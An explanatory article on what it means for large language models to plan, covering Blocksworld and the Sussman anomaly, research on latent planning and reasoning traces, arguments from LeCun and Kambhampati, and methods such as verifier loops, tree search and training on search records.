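# Planning in large language models, and what developers disclose about it

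## What planning is, and four things "a language model plans" can mean

Planning means choosing actions to reach a goal by working out what those actions would lead to. Computer scientists have written programs that plan for more than fifty years, at first for puzzles and robots, later for logistics and manufacturing. Developers instead train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict how a text continues. People nonetheless ask these models for travel itineraries, or for the steps a software agent should take next, and researchers disagree about whether the models plan when they answer. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about the word, because "the model plans" can mean at least four things.

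In the older field, a *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and a *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end. An *action* *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must hold before it can be performed, and effects, which are the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). The action is possible in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the new state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, defines a planning problem as ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is a domain that lists the possible facts and actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state that includes G, where each action is possible in the state in which it is taken.

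A program called a *verifier* can easily check a plan by stepping through the actions and testing each precondition. Finding a plan usually takes *search*, which means generating alternative courses of action, evaluating them and choosing among them. A *classical planner* is a conventional program that searches for a plan using a formal description of the task.

### A task that defeats one goal at a time

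Blocksworld is the standard toy problem in planning research. A hand moves blocks on a table one at a time, and can lift a block only if it is "clear", meaning nothing is on top of it. In the task below, C starts on top of A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

```
 start          goal
                 A
 C               B
 A   B           C
```

Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the domain and a second describes the task. The `stack` action here follows the *4 Op-blocks world* domain file from Chalmers, a Swedish university, with the variables renamed. The lines after it describe the three blocks.

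```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?under))
  :effect (and (on ?top ?under) (clear ?top) (handempty)
               (not (clear ?under)) (not (holding ?top))))

(:objects A B C)
(:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
       (clear C) (clear B) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

The other three actions are `unstack`, which takes a block off another block, and `pick-up` and `put-down`, which lift a block from the table and return it. A classical planner doesn't use the meanings of names, so its search runs exactly as before if `stack` and `clear` are replaced with random strings throughout. The same change removes many clues for a language model, because its training text is full of sentences about stacking things. Researchers call a task with its names replaced in this way an *obfuscated task*.

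The obvious approach, achieving the two goals one at a time, wastes actions. If the hand first gets A onto B, it moves C to the table, picks up A and stacks it on B, which takes four actions. To get B onto C, it must then take A off B, undoing the first goal, move B onto C, and put A back. That makes ten actions. Starting with B onto C is worse because it buries A under both of the other blocks, and the same method takes fourteen actions in total.

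Gerald Sussman used this task in 1973 to describe a program called HACKER, and it still carries the name "Sussman anomaly". Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traced the trouble to an assumption behind HACKER and an earlier planner, STRIPS, namely that a program can achieve each goal with its own separate stretch of plan. STRIPS did get there in the end, by redoing the work it had undone. HACKER could detect that it was about to break a finished goal and would try the other order, but that order breaks a goal too, so it ended up with the same long plan. The short solution mixes the goals together. It begins with a step towards "A on B" (clearing A), then finishes "B on C", then returns to A:

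1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

The ten-action plan starts with the same two actions. The plans differ at the third, when all three blocks are on the table and the hand can lift A or B. Either way, the fourth action completes one of the two goals. The difference shows only afterwards, because the hand can put A on top once B is on C, but if A is already on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. A program therefore has to check what each choice leads to. With three blocks this takes very little computation, since the hand and blocks have only 22 possible states. Ten blocks can be arranged in nearly 59 million ways, so a planner needs a way to estimate which states are worth examining.

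### How a language model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a computer runs all the text so far through the model's layers of arithmetic, which is called a *forward pass*. The model's *parameters* are the numbers fixed by training, and its *activations* are the intermediate numbers computed during the pass. The pass ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, stress that the appended token is all that distinguishes one pass from the next. An intermediate result, such as "A must wait until B is on C", can therefore influence later tokens either because the model has written it down or because the activations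 encode it without its being written.

A model's *reasoning trace* is the text it writes before its answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the procedure for DeepSeek-R1. The model produces many attempts at a problem, each a trace followed by an answer. A separate program checks the answers, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with correct answers more likely. Typically nothing in this procedure checks the trace, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning before it is sound or muddled.

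How much of this an outsider can examine depends on the developer. R1 is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download its parameters and record or change its activations. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a *closed* model, which outsiders can use only through the company's service. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, picks rhyme words ahead of time. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that outsiders cannot reproduce this finding, partly because the model is proprietary.

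Access to a model's reasoning traces is separate from access to its parameters. OpenAI hid o1's trace and sometimes showed a shortened account, called a *reasoning summary*, instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, ran a board-game tournament among 27 models but could analyse the reasoning of only 14, which they attribute to proprietary models returning only summaries. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that they could inspect the reasoning tokens of Google's closed Gemini models. The two accounts do not fully agree, and the visibility of a closed model's trace may depend on the company and the date.

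### Four claims

Someone who says that a language model plans may mean any of the following:

1. The model outputs valid plans.
2. The model's reasoning trace is a search, and this search determines the answer.
3. The model plans *latently*, in its activations, without writing the plan down.
4. Separate code runs a search around the model and calls it many times (*external search*).

Each can be true of the three-block task while the other three are false.

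A model can produce a valid plan without any search. Sussman's task has appeared in textbooks and lecture notes for decades, so a model's training data may well contain the six-action solution. Such a model can print the six lines from memory, each line cueing the next, and a verifier will accept them. Researchers call the presence of test problems in training data *contamination*, and *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) raises this concern about Blocksworld in particular. A small change to the task exposes the memorised answer. If B and C trade places, so that B starts on A and the goal is A on C and C on B, the recited plan fails at its first action because C is not on A.

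The evidence for valid output therefore comes from running a verifier on a model's answers to tasks it cannot have seen. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, checked every answer with a verifier called VAL, and repeated the test with random strings in place of names. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed models, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its plans.

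A trace can contain a search and still lead to a bad plan. For example, the model might compare two plans for the blocks in its trace. One is the six-action plan, and the other is "pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B", which takes four actions. The model chooses the second because it is shorter, and gives it as its answer. This is a real search, since the model evaluated alternatives and chose one, and that choice determined the answer. But the plan is invalid, because A is under C and the hand cannot lift it.

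To support this second claim, a researcher has to show that the trace has the structure of a search and that the answer depends on it. A trace can have that structure without affecting the answer. Chen and colleagues extracted the moves that models considered in their traces while playing four-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses. Most models did not look far ahead, and the deepest line in a trace averaged fewer than two moves, counting both players' moves. The deeper moves in the traces also seem to have had little influence on play, since a formula that ignored everything past the first move best fitted the moves the models chose. Correct answers are not enough to support the claim either. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, and the models often reached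 correct paths after traces that broke the algorithm's rules. The most direct test is to delete or rewrite parts of a trace and see whether the answer changes. This requires the full trace, because a summary may leave out the steps being tested.

Latent planning happens inside the model, before it writes the words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for it: an internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, the natural way to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" is with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model needs to have something like "accountant" in its activations one word early.

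A model might answer the blocks problem immediately, with no trace. Its activations could represent the closing line "stack A on B" before it writes anything, and that representation could lead it to write "unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A" first. The model would then meet both conditions, but its plan would still be invalid because it reaches only half of the goal. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found both success without signs of planning and planning without success in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. It completed a rhyming couplet with no sign of having chosen the rhyme in advance. On one coding problem, the version without instruction training planned towards the wrong word and got the program wrong.

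Evidence for latent planning has to come from the activations, but finding the later word there isn't enough. Researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. Researchers therefore also need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see whether the output changes. The two methods can give very different results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read upcoming rhymes from the activations of three model families, but when they intervened, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

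Even a successful intervention shows something weaker than search, because a model can meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions by fixing on one rhyme and writing towards it, without comparing alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) separately measures how far ahead a model's computations reach and whether they include other possible continuations. Training data that contains searches does not show that a model searches internally either. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes a model trained on written-out A\* searches for a number puzzle, and explicitly does not assume that the model runs A\* internally.

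The last meaning is external search, in which a short program keeps track of the blocks and asks a model for one action at a time. The program rejects actions the rules forbid, avoids states it has already visited and backs up when it runs out of options. Because there are only 22 states, it will find a valid plan even if the model's suggestions are little better than random. If the same model is asked for the whole plan at once, it may write "stack A on B, stack B on C", which fails at the first step because the hand is empty. The model suggests actions, but the combined system does the planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more serious version, in which a model drafts whole plans and external verifiers send back criticism until one passes. The verifiers guarantee that the final plan is valid.

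Showing that a system uses external search requires its code or a reliable account of the code. To find out how much the model contributes, researchers also have to run the model and the search loop separately. Both are difficult with a closed service, because an answer looks the same whether the model wrote it in one run or a program selected it from a hundred runs.

Much of the disagreement over planning arises because people switch between these claims without saying so. The title of the 2024 paper by Kambhampati and colleagues says that models can't plan and recommends building planning systems out of them. These positions are consistent if "plan" means valid output in the first half of the title and external search in the second. Kambhampati and colleagues also object, with some justification, that other researchers credit models with planning when the models have only supplied planning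 knowledge, which is a sensible list of steps that nobody has checked for conflicts, such as "Get A onto B, then get B onto C."

Their own argument also jumps from a model's output to the process behind it. They report that GPT-4's plans were valid only about 12% of the time and that obfuscation made the results worse, and conclude that models are probably retrieving plans rather than making them. Corrêa and colleagues reply with newer output figures, in which the best model solves more tasks than leading classical planners, and suggest that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling". That may be true if the question is whether models can produce valid plans. Chen and colleagues object that both camps argue mainly from results, and no score, high or low, shows whether the model searched.

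## The argument that next-token prediction cannot plan

Some researchers think the way language models work already rules planning out, whatever their test scores. The best-known versions of this case come from Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Both have in mind *autoregressive* models, meaning models that write one token at a time. Put together, their premises are:

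1. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, while planning may need a search that grows with the problem.
2. Small errors compound, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong somewhere.
3. Models can't reliably check their own plans, so they can't repair bad ones.
4. Models retrieve plans from their training data instead of deriving them.

The argument about compounding errors comes mainly from LeCun, and the arguments about checking and retrieval come mainly from Kambhampati. Both make the argument about computation. They developed most of these arguments before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and several of the premises look weaker for a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

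### Fixed computation per token

A forward pass takes the text through the same number of layers whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard planning problem. The amount of arithmetic increases with the length of the text but not with the difficulty of the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun likewise listed the constant number of steps between input and output as a basic weakness of these models.

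Kambhampati's group offers a thought experiment in which someone asks a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, and the model replies yes or no. No program can answer every such question in finite time, because when the answer is no, the search for a proof may run forever. The model still replies as quickly as it does to any other question. Its quick answers therefore can't all be right, but the thought experiment doesn't show that they are usually wrong. A classical planner with a one-minute time limit also has to give up or guess on some tasks.

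The obvious reply is that models can write before they answer. A trace of 5,000 tokens means 5,000 more forward passes, and each can build on the tokens from earlier ones. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, arguing that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes "the nature of the original prompt/training". That is fair if a person has to supply the steps, but much less convincing for a reasoning model, which writes its own.

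In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the same group (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) later tested o1 and reported that it adapts its running time to the question, whereas an older model's running time depends only on the length of its output. An early version, o1-preview, took 40 seconds on average for a set of Blocksworld tasks and 111 seconds for obfuscated versions of the same tasks. Fast Downward, a classical planner, took 0.12 seconds in both cases. Both versions of the tasks required the same amount of search, so o1-preview's extra time seems to have been due to the unfamiliar wording.

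Kambhampati and colleagues have since found a starker mismatch between trace length and problem difficulty. They accept as "beyond dispute" that writing intermediate tokens improves results, but they also tested a model trained on written-out A\* searches of complicated mazes. On an empty grid, where A\* needs hardly any steps, the model often wrote an extremely long trace, in many cases until it reached its token limit. Extra tokens make more computation available, but a model may waste it. This is a good reason to doubt that long traces are searches, but it does not show that models cannot search.

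### A limit on every planner

A 1994 proof by Tom Bylander makes precise the idea that search grows with the problem. It shows that deciding whether a classical planning task has any valid plan is *PSPACE-complete* when the task's facts and actions are listed in full. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as anything in the class. A program can quickly translate any other PSPACE problem into a planning task, so a fast method for all planning tasks would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Nearly all complexity theorists expect that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

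A task described by *k* facts, each true or false, can have up to 2^*k* states, and sometimes even the shortest plan has to pass through a great many of them. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between three pegs, the shortest solution for *d* discs takes 2^*d* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and over a million for twenty. Even a planner that never made a wrong choice would need that many steps to write out the solution.

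The PSPACE-completeness proof applies to Fast Downward and to people as much as to language models, so it gives no reason to think that language models are worse planners. It is also a result about the worst case, and many familiar domains are far easier. In Blocksworld, finding the shortest plan is hard, but a planner can find a valid one without search by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. PSPACE-completeness therefore doesn't explain why a model fails to produce any valid plan for five blocks.

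Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview could recognise that a task has no solution. They gave it 100 small Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals. It correctly called 27% of them unsolvable, but for 54% it wrote a full plan, which could not have been valid. The tasks had three to five blocks, few enough for an ordinary program to check every state.

### Compounding errors

LeCun's argument about errors fits on one slide. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and let *n* be the number of tokens. The first token is safe with probability 1 − *e*, the first two with probability (1 − *e*)², and so on, which gives

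P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 200, P is about 0.13. A model that gets 99 tokens in 100 right would therefore fail on most answers of a few paragraphs. LeCun adds on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In earlier posts, quoted on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he acknowledged that training can reduce *e* but said it cannot remove the problem.

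The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies the assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that states it, and according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

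The share of long answers a model gets right depends on how its errors are distributed, as well as on its average error rate. Suppose a model understands half of its tasks and makes no errors on them, but gets 2% of tokens wrong in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%. If every token independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the model would get 13% of its 200-token answers right. Instead it gets about 51% right, because its errors are concentrated in half of the answers.

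Recovery matters even more. A model that writes a trace can draft a plan, detect that the third action is impossible and start again from there. If it corrects 95% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.0005, and P for 200 tokens rises to about 0.90. P still falls toward zero as the answer gets longer, because one error in twenty goes uncorrected. Miranda instead models the answer as moving between two states, on track and off track, with a chance *r* of getting back on track at every step. The probability of being on track then settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*), however long the answer gets. The last column below uses *r* = 0.2.

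| Tokens | No repair (*e* = 0.01) | 95% of errors repaired | Recovery possible at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 20,000 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.95 |

The dispute is therefore about whether some share of errors is beyond repair. Miranda proposes testing this by measuring how success falls with length and seeing which curve fits, but gives no results. Models' later achievements provide indirect evidence. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in one shot in May 2026. That would be close to impossible if the model made a fatal error in every hundred tokens, so either the error rate has become tiny or the model recovers from most of its mistakes.

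Many planning mistakes aren't fatal. In Sussman's three-block task, stacking A on B too early is a poor move, but it leads to the ten-action plan, which is valid. The hand in Blocksworld can undo any of its actions, so only an action the rules forbid can ruin a written plan. Some mistakes in other domains are permanent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out.

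Errors also accumulate in the kind of system LeCun wants to build instead, as they do in anything that predicts many steps ahead. In his design, a *world model* predicts the state that an imagined series of actions would lead to, and the system searches for the series that best meets its objective. This is planning in the ordinary sense, but it depends on a long chain of predictions. 字母榜's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026) describes LeCun's H-JEPA, which stacks several world models so that the upper ones can plan coarsely, in fewer and larger steps. One reason for the stacking is that prediction errors accumulate in a single-level model over a long task. On one maze test, such a model succeeded only 18% of the time.

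LeCun himself now emphasizes other arguments. In the 2024 lecture he listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things autoregressive models are not good for. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that next-word prediction does very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that the real world is much harder to predict than language (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). In November he estimated that the largest models train on roughly 100 terabytes of text, about as much data as a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes (杨, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). He concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI. He may be right about physical tasks, such as a robot working in a kitchen, but his argument has little bearing on a planning task whose rules fit on one page.

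### Whether models can check plans

Kambhampati claims that models are bad at checking, which would limit their ability to correct their own plans, since a model can only repair errors it notices. His group asked GPT-4 to colour graphs, giving each point a colour so that no two connected points match, and to judge finished colourings. It was no better at judging than at colouring. When it criticised its own attempts and tried again, the results got worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and went on to produce a wrong one.

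Many people had expected language models to be better at checking answers than at finding them, since for many problems checking takes less computation. Kambhampati replied in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM that this matters little for a system that retrieves its answers, because it does neither computation. His group added in 2024 that there was no reason to expect useful criticism from models trained only on correct material and not on corrections. Reasoning models get something closer to training on corrections. When a trace contains a mistake and its repair and ends in a correct answer, training makes the whole trace more likely, including the repair.

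In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) worked out in theory when transformers, the layered design behind nearly all large language models, can learn to check plans. They ask whether a transformer that has learned to judge short plans will also judge longer ones correctly. If it won't, no finite set of examples can fully teach it to verify plans.

The answer depends on how actions change facts, because a verifier must know which facts hold at every step of a plan. In a *delete-free* domain, actions only make facts true, so a fact holds if it held at the start or if any action has added it since. In a *well-formed* domain, every effect makes a real change, so no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. A verifier can therefore track each fact by counting. The count starts at 1 if the fact held at the beginning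 and 0 if it didn't, goes up by 1 for every action that adds the fact, and goes down by 1 for every action that deletes it. The count is 1 when the fact holds and 0 when it doesn't.

In Sussman's task, for instance, the count for "A is clear" starts at 0. Unstacking C raises it to 1, picking up A returns it to 0, and stacking A on B raises it to 1 again. Transformers can count like this over any length of text, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to verify plans in every delete-free or well-formed domain, even when the plans are longer and involve more objects than those in training.

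Counting fails once actions can have redundant effects. Suppose one action puts red balls in a bag, another takes all the red balls out, and both are allowed at any time. After "add, add, remove" the count is 1, but the bag contains no red balls. The verifier has to find the last action that made a difference, and transformers trained on short sequences tend not to learn a way of doing this that works on long ones. *Conditional effects*, where the result of an action depends on the current state, are harder still. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours, so the verifier has to determine whether the number of presses affecting each light is odd or even. Sarrof and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails in some domains of each kind, but not that it fails in all of them.

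The proofs assume an idealised form of training that always finds the simplest transformer that is right on every short example. Real training may not find it, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained small models of GPT-2's design on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. The models stayed accurate in the well-formed and delete-free domains, became less accurate as plans got longer on the bag task with redundant effects, and did no better than chance on Lights Out. When the researchers rewrote Lights Out to be well-formed, with a separate action for each combination of on and off lights that a press might act on, the models generalised perfectly.

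Well-formed domains are common. In the learning track of a 2023 planning competition, 70% of the domains come with task generators that can produce only well-formed tasks. The negative results also concern models that give a verdict immediately after reading the plan. A model that writes out the state after each action only has to update the last state it wrote, which should remove much of the difficulty. "Models cannot verify plans" is therefore too strong as a general principle, though GPT-4 is still a poor judge of graph colourings, and a model that can check a plan may be unable to find one.

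### From "approximate retrieval" to "approximate reasoner"

The remaining claim is that models only retrieve, which Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". His column illustrates it with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to answer it well may have shown real analytical skill, but one who answers it well today has probably studied a list of interview questions. Kambhampati tested models on obfuscated planning problems, and GPT-4 did badly. He did not think that extra training on solved planning problems would teach models to plan, because any improvement would come from turning planning into a memory task.

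That last step makes the claim very hard to refute. Everything a model can do comes from its training, so if skill acquired in training counts as retrieval, no result could count as planning. The obfuscation test is better because a model could pass it.

Valmeekam and colleagues changed their wording with o1. They wrote that earlier models "can roughly be viewed as approximate retrievers", while o1 seemed to have been trained as "an approximate reasoner". They had long held that retrieval alone could not solve planning in general, and o1 did far better than any earlier model on obfuscated tasks. They still objected to its high cost and the lack of any guarantee that its plans are valid, and still recommended pairing it with an external verifier.

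Kambhampati has since partly returned to his earlier view. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that reasoning models probably still do approximate retrieval, which he placed "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace works like muttering to yourself to jog your memory. The words don't have to form an argument as long as they make the right answer easier to retrieve. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed in the same article, saying that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons "like a human would". But OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of that model's trace.

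Kambhampati also said that such models succeed by "stitching together" a plausible result from the many examples they have absorbed. He contrasted this with planning, but his group said in 2024 that assembling the pieces is what planning adds to planning knowledge. A model that stitches remembered pieces into a valid plan for a new task has done that part, though it has no assurance that the method will work next time. Kambhampati did ask for such assurance in the 2023 column, writing that a shortcut isn't reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct, but few human planners would meet that standard.

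## Ways to add planning to a language model

A separate program, called a verifier, can provide the assurance Kambhampati asked for by checking every plan before anyone acts on it. It then matters much less whether the model derived the plan, retrieved it or guessed. This is the simplest of five methods for getting plans out of a language model. The second, tree search, keeps a record of partial plans and uses the model to extend them. The third and fourth train the model to write out something like a search before it answers. In the fifth, the model writes the code for part of a planner, and the planner can then run without the model.

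### Draft, check, try again

The LLM-Modulo loop proposed by Kambhampati and colleagues has four steps:

1. The model reads the task and drafts a whole plan.
2. Software, often the same model, converts the draft into the notation the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier steps through the plan and reports what is wrong with it.
4. If the plan passes, the system returns it. If not, a controller puts the errors into a new prompt and the model drafts again.

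A verifier given the faulty four-action plan for Sussman's task would report that the third action is impossible because A is not clear, which gives the model a specific error to fix. Some verifiers report only that the plan failed, and others suggest a repair.

The search happens in the loop and is crude. The system generates candidate plans and rejects the bad ones, but each new candidate is just the model's next guess. The loop is *sound*, because any plan it returns is valid, but not *complete*, because it may never find a plan even when one exists. Its soundness also depends on the description of the domain. If that description omits opening hours, the verifier will accept a plan to visit a museum when it is closed.

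In Kambhampati and colleagues' tests, the loop reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% on Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane. On obfuscated Blocksworld it reached only about 10%. These 2023 results are weak evidence about current models, but they show how such a loop behaves. GPT-4 solved about a third of Blocksworld tasks on its first attempt. If each draft had an independent one-in-three chance of being valid, 15 drafts would solve more than 99% of tasks. The loop solved far fewer, probably because the model kept failing the same tasks even after its errors were pointed out. The obfuscated tasks are the extreme case, since a verifier helps little if the model never drafts anything close to a valid plan.

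Each round requires another call to the model. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on any task it can handle. The loop makes more sense for tasks that are hard to write in PDDL, such as planning a trip within a budget and with a good mix of attractions. On one set of travel tasks, the best prompting method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time. Ten rounds of automated criticism improved results about sixfold but still failed on most of the trips.

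A user of a system with a verifier would notice uneven waiting times and would sometimes get no plan at all. Getting no plan is the stronger sign of a verifier, because a model on its own often gives a plan anyway, as o1-preview did on many impossible tasks. A verifier would have rejected all of those plans.

### Searching a tree of partial plans

The loop requires a whole new draft even when only one step was bad. Tree search works on partial plans, so it can keep a good beginning and try different continuations. The usual version is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which DeepMind used in AlphaZero, its program for Go, chess and shogi. The search program stores a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. It then runs many *simulations*, each with four steps. The program follows promising branches from the starting state until it reaches an unexplored node, uses the language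 model to propose possible next actions there, estimates how good the new state is, and updates the average estimates along the path. The estimate usually comes from a *value model*, a neural network trained to predict whether a state will lead to success.

At each node on the way down, the program picks the action *a* with the highest score:

score(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* · P(*s*, *a*) · √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

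Q is the average value of the simulations that took this action from state *s*. P is the probability the language model gives the action. N(*s*) counts the simulations that have continued from this state, and N(*s*, *a*) counts those that took this action. The constant *c* sets how strongly the program favours actions it has rarely tried.

Suppose that in Sussman's task the hand has already moved C to the table, and the model leans towards picking up A because the goal mentions "A on B" first. After 16 simulations, with *c* = 1 and made-up values, the scores might be:

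| Action | P | N(*s*, *a*) | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.60 |
| Pick up B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.85 |
| Pick up C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.1 × 4/3 = 0.33 |

The program picks up B, although the model gave A twice the probability. If this simulation reaches the finished tower and returns a value of 1, Q for B rises to 0.66 and B's next score is 0.91, so the program will choose it again. After the last simulation, the program usually commits to the action it has tried most often.

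Whether the search guarantees a correct result depends on what the program can check. In Blocksworld, ordinary code can apply the rules and recognise the goal, so any plan the search completes is valid. There may be no code that can check the intermediate steps of a mathematical word problem, and the search then finds an answer that the value model rates highly, which may be wrong.

More search can make a language model's answers worse. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaZero-style search on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 56.7% with a medium budget of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem and fell to 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. Sampling 32 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest value did about as well as the larger search, reaching 53.4% with 3,500 tokens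 per problem. In the problems it got wrong, the search had kept returning to a few actions and neglected the rest.

Ugadiarov and colleagues fixed this by changing how the program divides its simulations among the actions at the top of the tree. With eight candidate actions and 24 simulations, for example, it tries all eight once, then the best four twice more each, then the best two four more times each. With this rule and a different source of randomness, accuracy at the largest budget rose to 58.4% without any change to the model. The gain is modest for so many tokens, but it shows that the search rule can be the cause of poor results from tree search.

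A tree search usually needs a model call for every simulation. The program cannot show a step until it has compared the alternatives, so the user might notice the answer arriving in bursts, or all at once after a long wait. The user does not see the discarded branches.

### Training on the record of a search

Researchers can also record every step a search program takes and train a model on those records. The trained model then writes out its own search, followed by a plan, without running the search program.

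In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained a model on text that logs each step of an A\* search and then gives the plan. A\* always explores next the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. In a maze, the line `create 0 1 c1 c2` means that A\* has added the square at position (0, 1) to its list of squares to explore, that reaching it takes one move, and that the goal is an estimated two moves further on.

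They then trained the model to search less. For each Sokoban puzzle in the training set, the model wrote 32 traces with plans, and the researchers kept the shortest trace that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original. After three rounds of retraining on these traces, the model, called Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of new puzzles, and its traces had 26.8% fewer steps than those of A\*. It was not necessarily faster, since a conventional program needs almost no computation for each step, while the model needs several forward passes.

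It is less clear how much of this success came from the written search. A model of the same size trained only on the finished plans found optimal ones for 86.8% of the puzzles, and a model 17 times larger reached 92.2%. Search traces helped much more in the maze experiments, especially when there was little training data or the mazes were large. Some of those results also bear on LeCun's argument about compounding errors. On more than 90% of the test mazes, models trained on traces reproduced thousands of tokens without a mistake. For a sequence of 2,000 tokens, that implies an error rate of about one in 19,000 per token, far below the one in a hundred that makes LeCun's argument look strong.

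In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on searches that included wrong turns, some of which never reached a solution. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 41, a search might try 5 + 7 = 12, reach 12 × 3 + 2 = 38, go back, and then find 5 × 7 + 2 × 3. The researchers generated 500,000 such searches using 12 strategies. About 57% of the searches reached the target. A model trained on them solved 51% of new problems, while the same kind of model trained on 500,000 perfect solutions solved 26%.

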